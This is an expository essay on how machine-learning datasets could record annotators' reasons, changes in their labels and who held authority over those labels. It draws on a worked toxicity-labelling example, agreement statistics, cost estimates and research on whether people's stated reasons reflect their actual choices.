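# Recording annotators' reasons, changes of view and institutional power in machine learning datasets

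## What datasets record about their labels and what they leave out

Developers train and test many machine learning models on examples that people have labelled. A person marks a comment as toxic or harmless, or outlines a tumour on a scan, and the model learns to reproduce such judgements on new material. This labelling is called annotation, and the annotators may be crowd workers, employees of a specialist company, students, experts, or the researchers themselves. Because annotators make mistakes and disagree, a project often collects several labels for each item and combines them into one, commonly by majority vote. This step is called aggregation, and its result is often known as "ground truth".

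Released datasets usually contain the items and their final labels, but little about how each label was produced. Researchers have proposed three additions. A rationale is an annotator's reason for a label, given as highlighted words, a category from a list, or free text. Longitudinal annotation follows the same annotators over weeks or longer to measure changes in their labels. Power-structure metadata records who commissioned, defined, supervised and checked the labels, who could overrule them, and on what terms the annotators worked.

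### One comment on its way to a label

Suppose a company that runs a discussion site wants a filter for toxic comments. The company is the client, which commissions the labels and sets the categories. It hires a vendor, a firm that supplies and manages annotators. One of the comments the annotators must label reads, "You people always make it about yourselves."

The client settles on two labels, toxic and not toxic. It had considered a third, "borderline", but dropped it because the filter must either hide a comment or show it. It takes its definition from a worked example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". An annotator who finds a comment borderline now has no way to say so, and the published file will not show that the client considered a third label.

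The vendor then writes guidelines that tell annotators how to apply a set of labels somebody has already fixed. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes this as the usual order. In week five the client complains that the labels miss veiled insults, so the vendor adds a rule that a hostile generalisation about a group counts as toxic even if the comment does not name the group. The file will contain labels from before and after the change, with nothing to show which are which.

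In week six, three annotators see the comment without the surrounding conversation. Annotator A marks it toxic because she has heard "you people" used against her own ethnic group. In week one she had marked a nearly identical comment not toxic. She may have changed her mind since then, grown tired, or followed the new rule. Annotator B finds the comment rude but marks it not toxic because he doubts that anyone would leave over it. Annotator C also marks it not toxic, because he takes it to be about rival football supporters. B and C gave the same label for different reasons. The rest of the conversation might have shown whether C was right about whom the comment meant, but it would not have settled B's doubt about whether anyone would leave.

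Finally, a reviewer at the vendor checks a sample of answers against the new rule. The sample includes C's answer but not B's. She changes C's label to toxic, and the majority vote then determines the final label.

| Stage | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| After review | toxic | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Published file | absent | absent | absent | toxic |

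Publishing the individual answers is a partial remedy. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) advises developers to consider releasing them alongside the final label, since aggregation can hide informative disagreement and exclude the views of minority annotators. Individual answers reveal label variation, which is differences between labels that may reflect real differences in interpretation and not only mistakes. In this case, though, a file made after the review would show two votes to one for toxic, even though the annotators themselves had voted two to one against that label.

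Rationales would distinguish B's reading from C's. A's change of label is harder to interpret, because that requires her earlier answer, the dates of both answers, and the version of the instructions in force each time. Only a record of authority would show that a reviewer reversed the outcome based on a rule that began as a client's complaint. That record should also cover the terms of work, because they affect what annotators are willing to answer. Díaz and colleagues, citing fieldwork by Milagros Miceli and others, write that workers tend to resolve ambiguity by guessing the requester's view. They also cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, so C has little reason to argue with the reviewer.

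### Measuring agreement

Many projects publish a figure for inter-annotator agreement, that is, how far different annotators give the same labels to the same items. The plain percentage flatters them. Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if both use one label for nearly everything. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

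A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. They agree that 5 are toxic and 85 are not, and they disagree on the other 10, of which each annotator labels 5 toxic. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used "toxic" for 10% of the comments, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

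The free-marginal version of kappa does not account for how often the annotators used each label and sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With two labels that is 0.5, so the same 100 comments score (0.90 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. Both figures are correct, but each measure can mislead. Ordinary kappa falls steeply when one label is rare, as "toxic" usually is, and can make careful work look poor. The free-marginal version can be inflated by unused labels. If the client had offered four labels and the annotators had used only two, the score would have been 0.87 for the same answers. A reader can calculate both versions from the individual labels, but a reader who has only a published kappa needs at least the percentage agreement and the number of labels as well.

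For three or more annotators, the usual measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which calculates observed agreement as the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. For the comment above, the reviewer reversed the published label, but observed agreement did not change because one pair in three agreed both before and after the review.

### Applying one definition or capturing differences

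How much agreement to seek among annotators depends on how the labels will be used. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In a prescriptive project, the guidelines set out one view, and annotators are asked to apply it even if they disagree. In a descriptive project, annotators are asked for their own views, and the dataset is treated as a very detailed survey.

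Their experiment shows how much the choice affects the results. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, all of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They took the posts from an existing hate speech corpus, choosing only those on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

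| Group | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The last column is recalculated from the published percentages, which narrows the gap between the groups but does not close it. The control group, which was given a one-sentence definition, agreed no more than the group asked for opinions. A client who supplies only a definition like this and expects annotators to apply a consistent policy will probably get a mixture of their personal views. The posts were chosen to be unusually contentious, so these levels of agreement should not be assumed for ordinary data.

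The original majority labeled half of these posts hateful. In the personal-opinion group, however, the agreement and kappa imply that one of the two labels made up only about a fifth of the answers. Different people, different wording and the years between the two rounds could each explain the shift, and we can't tell from the labels alone which did.

The prescriptive aim suits anyone who has to treat like cases alike. A site that moderates comments needs a model that follows its policy, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* also matches content moderation with prescriptive guidelines. Disagreement is then useful because it shows that an annotator misapplied a rule or that the rule has a gap. Written guidelines also let others challenge the chosen view if the client publishes them, though Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators came out through a whistleblower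 in 2021. But somebody has to choose that view, and because no guidelines cover every case, annotators still rely on their own judgement for some.

A descriptive project can reveal differences between annotators that a single labeling policy would hide. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and other work in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Finding such differences takes many annotators per item, and three are too few to represent any group. One study they mention collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Without a correct answer to compare with, an accidental label also looks the same as a dissenting opinion, so kappa no longer measures the quality of the work and can at best indicate how subjective the task is.

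Many projects never state whether their labels are meant to capture annotators' differing beliefs (a descriptive aim) or to apply one belief consistently (a prescriptive aim). When Röttger and colleagues placed eleven English-language datasets of hate speech and abuse on a scale between these aims, they could not clearly match two of them to either. They had to infer the aim of even the three most descriptive datasets from the wording of the prompts.

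A project's aim determines which records are worth collecting. In a prescriptive toxicity project, the most useful reason is probably the number of the rule that the annotator applied. Free-text explanations from everyone would be expensive and would mostly repeat the guidelines. Versions of the rules and a list of overruled labels are worth more, since the labels are supposed to express somebody's policy and a reader should be able to find out whose. Change over time in such a project is drift, a systematic shift in an annotator's labelling whatever its cause, and the people running the project will want to detect and correct it. In a descriptive project, rationales are easier to justify because they help distinguish mistakes from considered judgments, and a change of view may itself be a finding. The record of authority can be shorter, but it still has to identify who framed the question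 and who chose the annotators.

### What the documentation templates ask

Three of the existing templates for describing a dataset bear on annotators. The best known, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), takes its idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions run from a dataset's motivation to its maintenance. They ask who created the dataset and on whose behalf, who funded it, who took part in collecting the data and what those people earned, whether anyone labelled the data, and whether the creators kept the raw version. They also ask about errata and support for older versions. Honest answers would reveal the client and the vendor behind the toxicity labels, but not the reviewer's change or why any annotator chose a label. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions.

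Data Statements are a template for documenting language data. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the current schema in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. The schema has 17 elements. One covers the annotators' number, age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages and training. It goes further than Datasheets by including the dates of annotation and by covering the people who wrote the guidelines as well as those who followed them, with a separate description for each role. Other elements cover links to the guidelines, agreement figures, funding sources and how the project set its pay. To protect privacy, however, McMillan-Major and Bender advise giving demographic information for the dataset as a whole rather than for each person. A reader might therefore learn that all the guideline authors shared a background, but the template gives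 no way to connect that fact with a particular label.

An earlier revision of the schema drew on a 2020 workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote statements for 29 datasets. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) reports that participants recommended drafting the statement while the dataset is still being built, because some information is harder to get later. This matters even more for the three records, because a project can look up its funder years later but cannot recover what annotator C had in mind in week six. Both teams also resist automating their templates because, they argue, writing by hand makes dataset creators think about what they are doing. A log of every value a label has had is a different kind of document that software should write, and it would complement the templates.

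*CrowdWorkSheets* comes closest to covering the three records. Díaz and colleagues wrote it specifically for crowdsourced annotation, and its questions cover the subjective aspects of the task, the exact instructions, which perspectives the project favoured or screened out, the platform, the pay, and the channels through which annotators could respond. It also asks whether anyone analysed patterns of disagreement, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether the annotations may change over time. No question asks for annotators' reasons or who had the power to alter an answer.

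The worked example in the same paper shows what a dataset can leave out even when the answers are conscientious. An imagined team has 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity on a four-point scale, with pay of at least $25 an hour. It gives annotators a free-text box for feedback, finds that most leave it blank, and omits the responses from the release. Each batch of 40 questions includes one attention test, two repeated questions, and two tweets that the research team has already rated. The team discards batches that fail two or more of these five checks, which make up 12% of the data. The checks are a sensible guard against careless clicking within a quarter of an hour, but they treat inconsistency only as a defect. Fleiss' kappa is 0.25, which the team attributes to real differences between demographic groups, and it releases every remaining answer without aggregating. This carries out the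 descriptive aim well. However, the team deliberately keeps no link between annotators and their answers, which protects privacy but also prevents annotators from withdrawing their labels and anyone from following one person's judgement over time.

A documentation template helps only if people fill it in. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) measured how much of the expected information appeared in the documentation of public datasets. Sections on intended uses were the most complete, followed by those on motivation. The sections on collection and data processing, where most facts about annotators would belong, were the least complete and often contained no information.

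### The Consensus Trap

*The Consensus Trap*, a literature review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent case against current practice. They gathered 30,897 records published between 2020 and 2025 from seven conferences on machine learning, language processing, human-computer interaction and the ethics of AI. They narrowed these to 3,043 with a keyword filter, to 489 by screening titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full texts. Three researchers then sorted the papers into themes by reflexive thematic analysis, in which analysts develop the categories through reading and interpretation.

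Annotators constantly make small discretionary decisions, such as how to crop an image or what to do with an item that almost fits a category. According to Munir and colleagues, these decisions are never recorded or reported, a problem they call "documentation debt". They also describe a "snapshot fallacy", in which projects treat labels as permanent facts although the judgements behind them belong to a particular moment. In their example, image tags for race and weight became more frequent during periods of social unrest and then stayed in the datasets indefinitely. They recommend versioned labels and update logs in which annotators note their discretionary decisions.

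The two themes have less support than the review's wording suggests. The review lists 26 of its 346 papers under the first theme and only four under the second. The small number is consistent with the complaint that researchers have overlooked the subject, but it is also little evidence for the claim about ageing labels. The word "never" is too strong for a thematic review that did not count how many datasets keep such records. That would take a different design, such as the audit of reporting in 1,603 papers described in the section on organisations.

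The selection of papers also favors venues that regularly publish criticism of data work, which supplied 291 of the final 346. The two technical conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, supplied about 70% of the initial records but only 55 of the final papers, partly because the researchers applied a stricter keyword filter to NeurIPS. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their seven prominent English-language venues underrepresent regional conferences, workshops and practitioners' writing, and they excluded journals. The review is openly critical of majority voting, which it describes as "a primary site of demographic discrimination", and offers little to projects that need one consistent policy.

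Munir and colleagues overstate their case when they write that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, changing the guidelines raised agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 with all twenty annotators counted. The guidelines may have suppressed the divergence before it reached the data, since the prompt told the higher-agreement group to disregard their feelings. But a client who publishes its guidelines shows readers which view it imposed, unlike one who drops dissenting annotators without saying so.

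## Collecting annotators' reasons for their labels

Annotators B and C both marked the comment "You people always make it about yourselves" as not toxic, but for different reasons. If the client wants to record those reasons, somebody has to ask the annotators for them, and the answers will depend a good deal on how and when they are asked.

### Five forms a reason can take

Researchers have collected reasons in five main forms. The table gives invented answers from all three annotators in each form.

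| Form | A (toxic) | B (not toxic) | C (not toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "You people" | nothing to mark | nothing to mark |
| Reason from a list | Hostile to a group | Rude, but nobody would leave | Not aimed at a protected group |
| Free text | "People say this about my ethnic group, and worse usually follows." | "Rude, but I can't see anyone leaving over it." | "Football fans winding each other up." |
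| Identity tag | "You people", tagged *ethnicity* | no tag | "You people", tagged *football supporter*, a tag he added himself |
| Discussion | Asks C where he sees football | Says this site is always rude | Admits that the comment doesn't mention football, but keeps his label |

Highlighting is the most common way to record annotators' reasons. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists just over forty datasets with recorded reasons, and in most of them annotators marked words, phrases or sentences in the text. Highlighting is quick and also works for images, where annotators can outline a region.

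Highlights show which words an annotator relied on, but not how she read them. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the method with film reviews that people labelled positive or negative. Two annotators sometimes gave the same review opposite labels and highlighted overlapping passages to support them. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

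Highlighting also fails when a label means something is absent. No word in the comment shows that it isn't toxic, so B and C have nothing to mark. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, where crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. A worker could paste in a sentence to show that a page was relevant, but no single sentence could show that the rest of the page was irrelevant. Some workers wrote "N/A" instead.

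Software can compare highlights by counting shared words, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Suppose A marks "You people" and a fourth annotator marks all seven words of the comment. Zaidan and colleagues counted a highlight as matched if another person's highlight overlapped it at all, so by their measure these two agree completely. A stricter measure, token-level F1, combines the share of A's words that the other person marked (2/2) with the share of the other person's words that A marked (2/7):

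F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/7) / (1 + 2/7) ≈ 0.44

Another measure divides the number of words both people marked by the number that either marked. That gives 2/7, or about 0.29, and a common convention treats anything below 0.5 as no match. But the two annotators may not disagree, since one may simply have been more thorough. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how much people mark, and that few projects ask for every relevant word. A dataset with highlights should therefore include the exact instruction.

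Choosing from a list is fast, and it works for negative labels too. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which assessors of Arabic web pages pasted an excerpt to justify "relevant" but chose from a prepared list to justify "not relevant", or wrote their own reason if nothing on the list fitted. The answers are easy to count and to compare between annotators, including with kappa. But annotators will often pick the nearest option. In the table, C's choice of "not aimed at a protected group" leaves out his guess about football. A sensible way to build the list is to collect free text from a pilot group and turn the frequent answers into options.

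Annotators who answer in free text can raise issues nobody thought to ask about. In an example from Kutlu and colleagues, a worker reviewing another worker's label for a page about dog adoption lowered it from "definitely relevant" to "probably relevant" because the site was Australian and the searcher was probably in the US. The task description did not mention location, so the worker's reason revealed a gap in it. But somebody has to read free text and sort it into categories, preferably with two people sorting the same sample independently to see whether they agree. Free text can also identify its writer, which matters when the project decides what to release.

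An identity tag links a passage to the part of the annotator's background that she thinks affected her reading. It therefore records something about her positionality, the social position and experience from which she judges. For example, a tag can show that she thought belonging to an ethnic minority affected how she read a particular passage, whereas a questionnaire might record only that she belongs to one. Analysts can count the tags for each passage and check them against the written explanations. However, asking for tags encourages annotators to find a connection with their identity even where there may not have been one.

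Discussion shows how a label stands up to an objection. C's admission would show the client that C's label rests on a guess, which his other answers don't make clear. Kutlu and colleagues cite experiments in which group chat produced accurate labels but took much more time. Discussion also ends the annotators' independence, because a confident colleague can talk someone out of a reasonable view. A project that uses discussion should save each person's label beforehand, compare it with their label afterwards, and note which argument came before each change. In a cheaper variant that Drapeau and others tried in 2016, each worker sees an argument for the opposite answer and can then keep or change their own.

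### What the early studies found about time and accuracy

Zaidan and colleagues wanted to train a classifier with fewer labelled examples. A program that learns from a positive review has to work out which of its words made it positive, and highlights narrow the search. For each highlighted passage, the researchers made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. They then required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review, the condition is:

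w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here x represents the words in the original, v represents the words left in the copy, w contains the weight the classifier gives each word, and μ is the required gap. The classifier may break the condition at a penalty, because some highlights are poor. With 1,600 training reviews, the method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%, so highlighting the other half added little.

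They also timed four people, two of the researchers and two paid students. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label with highlights as without. The fourth, a student who was unusually fast without highlights, took about 4.5 times as long. The four marked between five and eleven passages per review on average, so writing a short comment should take less extra work.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested whether crowd workers label more accurately when they give a reason. They had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge 700 web pages, with five judgements per page. In one version workers gave only a label, and in the other they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Individual workers' labels matched existing expert judgements 80% of the time with excerpts and 65% without.

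Kutlu and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment at greater length, report that a majority vote of five workers was right 92% of the time with excerpts and 84% without. This is hard to reconcile with the individual figure of 65%, because five workers with that accuracy who made their mistakes independently would reach only about 76% by majority vote. The eight-point gain is therefore a safer guide for planning than the fifteen-point gain.

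The researchers did not use the excerpts in calculating these figures, so the improvement must have come from the request itself, which probably made people read more carefully and made random clicking less worthwhile. This complicates record-keeping, because asking annotators for reasons can change the labels those reasons were supposed to explain.

The excerpts did help when a second worker reviewed the first one's answer. These reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong labels and introduced no new mistakes.

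Providing an excerpt took experienced workers little extra time. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. Newcomers to either version were much slower, and they sped up more gradually when they had to find an excerpt. A project that hires many people for a few items each therefore can't assume that excerpts will add only two seconds per item.

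Later results are mixed. *ER-Test* (2022), a paper on training language models with human explanations, ran a similar comparison with 250 workers. The workers had passed a qualifying task and earned at least $16 an hour, and the researchers removed low-effort answers by hand. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for labels alone and 0.70 for labels with highlights, so asking for highlights did not raise agreement in this case. Asking for reasons may help most in projects where many annotators would otherwise work carelessly.

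McDonnell and colleagues also discarded labels whose excerpts did not resemble anyone else's, which raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 25,000 judgements on a later set of pages. The filter would be a bad idea in a descriptive project anyway, because it would discard A's answer for being unusual.

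The evidence that free-text reasons improve accuracy is weaker. Drapeau and others found that asking workers to justify and reconsider their answers generally helped, but that spending the same money on additional labels helped more. In a 2017 image-labelling study, Chang and others found that asking for justifications raised accuracy only if somebody then used them. A client that wants only accurate labels should probably buy more labels first. The better argument for free text is that it lets other people see why an annotator chose a label.

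### Choosing the procedure

An annotator can explain either her own label or one that the project supplies as correct. Zaidan and colleagues built their training data with supplied labels. Supplied labels suit a project that wants to teach a model an agreed policy, but researchers can learn little from the resulting reasons about how annotators decide. If the reviewer changed C's label and the vendor then asked C to explain why the comment was toxic, he would have to invent an argument for someone else's reading.

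For this reason, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people to explain their own labels. They took 1,243 items from three existing datasets, two of review sentences and one of common-sense questions. Their annotators came from six groups: Black, Latino and White people, each split into those under 36 and those over 37. One person from each group chose a label for each item and then marked the words that supported it. The researchers left out review sentences whose existing label was neutral, because it is unclear what words would support that label. Annotators could still choose "no sentiment".

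The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 items (42%) where all six groups agreed on the label, so that different labels could not explain different highlights. The groups still marked different words. On the review sentences, the highlights of young Black annotators overlapped least with those of other groups, while White annotators' highlights were on average closest to everyone else's. The researchers also calculated which words had most influenced the predictions of 16 language models. These words tended to match the highlights of older annotators, White annotators or both, especially on the review sentences. A model could therefore give a label that all the groups accept while relying on words that only some of them highlighted.

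An important gap in the design is that only one person from each group labelled each item, so nobody can compare two young Black annotators, or two older White ones, on the same sentence. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the difference between groups is due to group membership and how much is the ordinary variation between any two people. The researchers also excluded people whose stated ethnicity did not match the platform's records. Many of these were Latino participants who described themselves as White, so the groups in the analysis are more sharply divided than those in the population.

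Annotators can give their reason before or after the label. An annotator who labels first may react quickly and then look for a justification, while one who starts with the reason may choose a different label after searching for evidence. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators marked evidence in five statements, judged a claim against them, and then briefly explained the decision. This order suits fact-checking, because the label should follow from the evidence. For toxicity judgements, it is better to ask for the label, then the reason, then let the annotator change the label, and to keep both versions. The next section considers whether such reasons can be trusted, using the AXLE experiment and the VariErr NLI dataset.

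Annotators tend to write filler when they are required to give reasons and to leave the box empty when reasons are optional. Kutlu and colleagues cite early advice from Omar Alonso, who found that when he required written feedback, many workers submitted unhelpful text that software could not easily remove. In the worked example from *CrowdWorkSheets*, most annotators left the optional box empty. Annotators who do fill it in are unlikely to be typical.

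Requiring reasons for only some labels can do more damage. If annotators have to explain "toxic" but not "not toxic", they can save time by choosing "not toxic". Kutlu and colleagues feared this effect, so they required an excerpt for both answers. They also provided a fixed sentence for workers to use when a page's text had not helped, and workers used it in about 10% of cases. A reasonable compromise is to require annotators to choose from a list that includes "I can't explain it", then offer an optional text box. Questions about a person's identity should always be optional.

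### Thirty people and two texts

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, combined highlights, identity tags and free text in a single procedure. They wanted people to say how their own position shaped a judgement as they made it, a practice the researchers call reflexive annotating. They hired 30 crowd workers through Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to judge the fairness of two short texts. One advertised an executive assistant job that required native English and encouraged women in particular to apply, because of their supposed gift for organisation. The other advertised luxury skincare. The researchers wrote both texts to contain strong gender cues.

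In the first stage, participants gave their ethnicity, gender and ability. In the second, they noted how each of these had helped or hindered them at work, in education or in other parts of life. In the third, the labelling stage, they rated the fairness of both texts, then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair. They attached identity tags to each passage, using eleven ready-made tags or adding their own, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers later invited all 30 participants to a one-hour interview, and five accepted.

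The tags showed that a participant could consider different parts of her identity relevant to different texts. One Black woman tagged gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, but ethnicity when she objected to the skincare text. A demographic questionnaire would have given the same description of her for both answers. Other participants drew on imagination instead of experience. A man who had never faced discrimination in hiring said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had.

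Reflection also made some people reconsider. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair" and then wrote that its language requirement would shut out bilingual people who spoke perfect English. She had given her rating before this reflection, so a file containing only ratings would still list her among those who saw no problem.

Some reasons were hard to interpret. One participant highlighted the word "exclusive" in the skincare text and wrote only that the text used it, so it is unclear whether she approved. Another said in her interview that she had not written that she approved of a passage because she thought it was obvious. Asking people to mark each highlight as fair or unfair would have prevented both problems with little extra work.

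Annotators' tags did not always match their written explanations. One woman wrote that people on lower incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, and added that gender norms make the pressure worse, but she tagged only gender. Arzberger and colleagues treat this as a mismatch, although the tag is incomplete rather than wrong. Counting the tags without reading the explanations would miss her point about income.

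The procedure upset some participants. One man found it emotional to think back to his childhood, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she learned that Prolific would not pass it on. Others wrote very little, and one participant's whole explanation was the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a deliberate refusal to put in more effort, but they quote no interview with the people who wrote them, and haste or confusion would explain the answers equally well.

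Readers also cannot check some of the reasons against the material. One woman found the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" encouraging, and another found it insulting. Neither that phrase nor the word "exclusive" appears in the skincare advertisement printed in the paper's appendix. Recorded reasons are of limited use without the exact version of the item the annotator saw.

The study had no comparison group that rated the texts without the first two stages, which asked people to think about their identity. The texts also contained plenty that people could connect to their identity. The results show that crowd workers can give detailed reasons of this kind when a project prompts them to, but not whether the procedure changed the ratings or how often identity would have affected them without it.

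### What reasons cost

Participants in the study by Arzberger and colleagues took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £4.80 a person and £2.40 a text. If a bare label takes nine seconds, it costs 2.25 pence at the same hourly rate. For 30,000 judgements, bare labels would cost £675 and the full procedure £72,000, about 107 times as much.

Nine seconds is a plausible time to label a short item. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) gives one company's averages as 6.8 seconds for a choice between two labels and 13.4 seconds for a choice among more. Those averages allow for several annotators working in parallel, so the paid time per label may be longer.

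The comparison is still rough. The 32 minutes include an introduction and the first two stages, which each person would need to complete only once. If these took 12 minutes, which is a guess, each text took 10. With 300 people judging 100 texts each, the total would fall to £45,540. However, each person would spend about 17 hours on the work, and nobody has tested whether people reflect as carefully on the hundredth text as on the second. The two texts were also longer than a typical comment, so the procedure would cost less for comments. But the totals leave out platform fees and the cost of reading the 30,000 explanations, which would take 500 hours at one minute each.

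The client can save far more by asking for fewer reasons. Suppose that the 30,000 judgements consist of three labels for each of 10,000 comments, and that annotators disagree on one comment in five. The disputed comments then account for 6,000 judgements. The table shows what reasons would add to the £675 for bare labels if highlighting doubles the labelling time and writing a sentence takes 45 seconds. Several studies in the survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues found that highlighting at most doubled the time. The 45 seconds is a guess, since the survey leaves the time needed for free text as an open question.

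| Form of reason | All 30,000 judgements | 6,000 on disputed comments | Random sample of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | £675 | £135 | £34 |
| One sentence of free text | £3,375 | £675 | £169 |
| Full reflexive procedure | £72,000 | £14,400 | £3,600 |

Highlights are cheap enough to collect for every judgement, if they suit the labels. Asking annotators for a sentence of free text each time would multiply the budget by six, but asking only about disputed comments would double it. The full procedure makes sense only for a small sample, or for a few items where the client has a strong need to understand a disagreement.

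Reasons collected only for disputed comments are a poor basis for describing the whole dataset. If A had also chosen "not toxic", there would have been no dispute, and the client would not have learned that B and C had read the comment differently. A random sample can catch such cases. If 10% of 1,500 randomly chosen reasons show that the annotator misunderstood a rule, the true share is probably between 8.5% and 11.5%, though the range is somewhat wider if a few annotators wrote most of the answers. A project that can afford it could collect a sentence from everyone involved in a dispute, plus a random sample of the rest, for less than £850.

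Reasons for randomly sampled labels and reasons for disputed labels should be requested at different times. For the random sample, the software can request a reason immediately after the label, without warning, so that annotators do not take special care over those items. It cannot identify a dispute until the other annotators have answered, which may be days later. The annotator should then see the item and her own earlier label, but not her colleagues' labels, and she should be free to say that she has changed her mind or no longer remembers. In both cases the project should record which judgements came with a request and when the annotator saw it, since the request may have affected the label.

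## Checking whether recorded reasons can be trusted

Suppose annotator B labels a comment "not toxic" and explains that nobody would leave the site over it. The client might ask whether that thought led him to choose the label, whether it is a good argument for the label even if it didn't, and whether he would have chosen the same label if nobody had asked him to explain it. The answer to any one of these questions could be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

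### Whether the reason caused the label

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, using shared beliefs about why people make such choices. These explanations are often right, because a choice often does have its usual cause.

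In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's answer and then ask the person to explain it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes handed them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with a detail that only the rejected face had. In a later version closer to annotation, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral or political statements, then reversed two of the statements on the completed form. When the researchers asked about the ratings, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and just over half argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

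In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) make the common assumption that explanations written while labelling record annotators' reasoning at the time rather than later rationalisation. But people in the choice-blindness experiments made up explanations very soon after choosing. Because those experiments relied on trickery, they show that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do. An annotator who looks up a rule and applies it probably knows which rule it was, but reasons given for quick impressions of tone deserve more suspicion.

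A project can test a reason by changing what the annotator cited. If annotator A cites "You people", the vendor can show other annotators the same comment with "You all" instead. Fewer toxic labels would mean the phrase matters to annotators in general, though not necessarily that it swayed A.

The test should collect reasons for both versions, because a label can stay the same while the reason for it changes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which the same annotators judged statements against a text and against an image, and explained their labels each time. The researchers sorted 850 pairs of explanations by hand. In 391 pairs, the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare. The reason differed in 157 of those (40%). The researchers had selected items on which the pattern of disagreement shifted between text and image, so the share is probably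 lower elsewhere.

A reason that did not cause the label can still be worth keeping as a justification. A lawyer can challenge a judge's written reasons without knowing what swayed the judge, and a reviewer can assess B's argument in the same way. In a pilot for McDonnell and colleagues' study of web pages, crowd workers agreed with one of the researchers but not with the official expert judgements. Nobody could work out why the experts had decided as they did, so the researchers abandoned that set of judgements. A sentence of explanation from each expert, even one thought of afterwards, would have given the researchers something to check.

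A justification records the reason an annotator gave, but it is much weaker evidence of what the annotator was thinking. A dataset's documentation should therefore call the field "reason given" rather than "reason for the decision".

### Whether the reason supports the label

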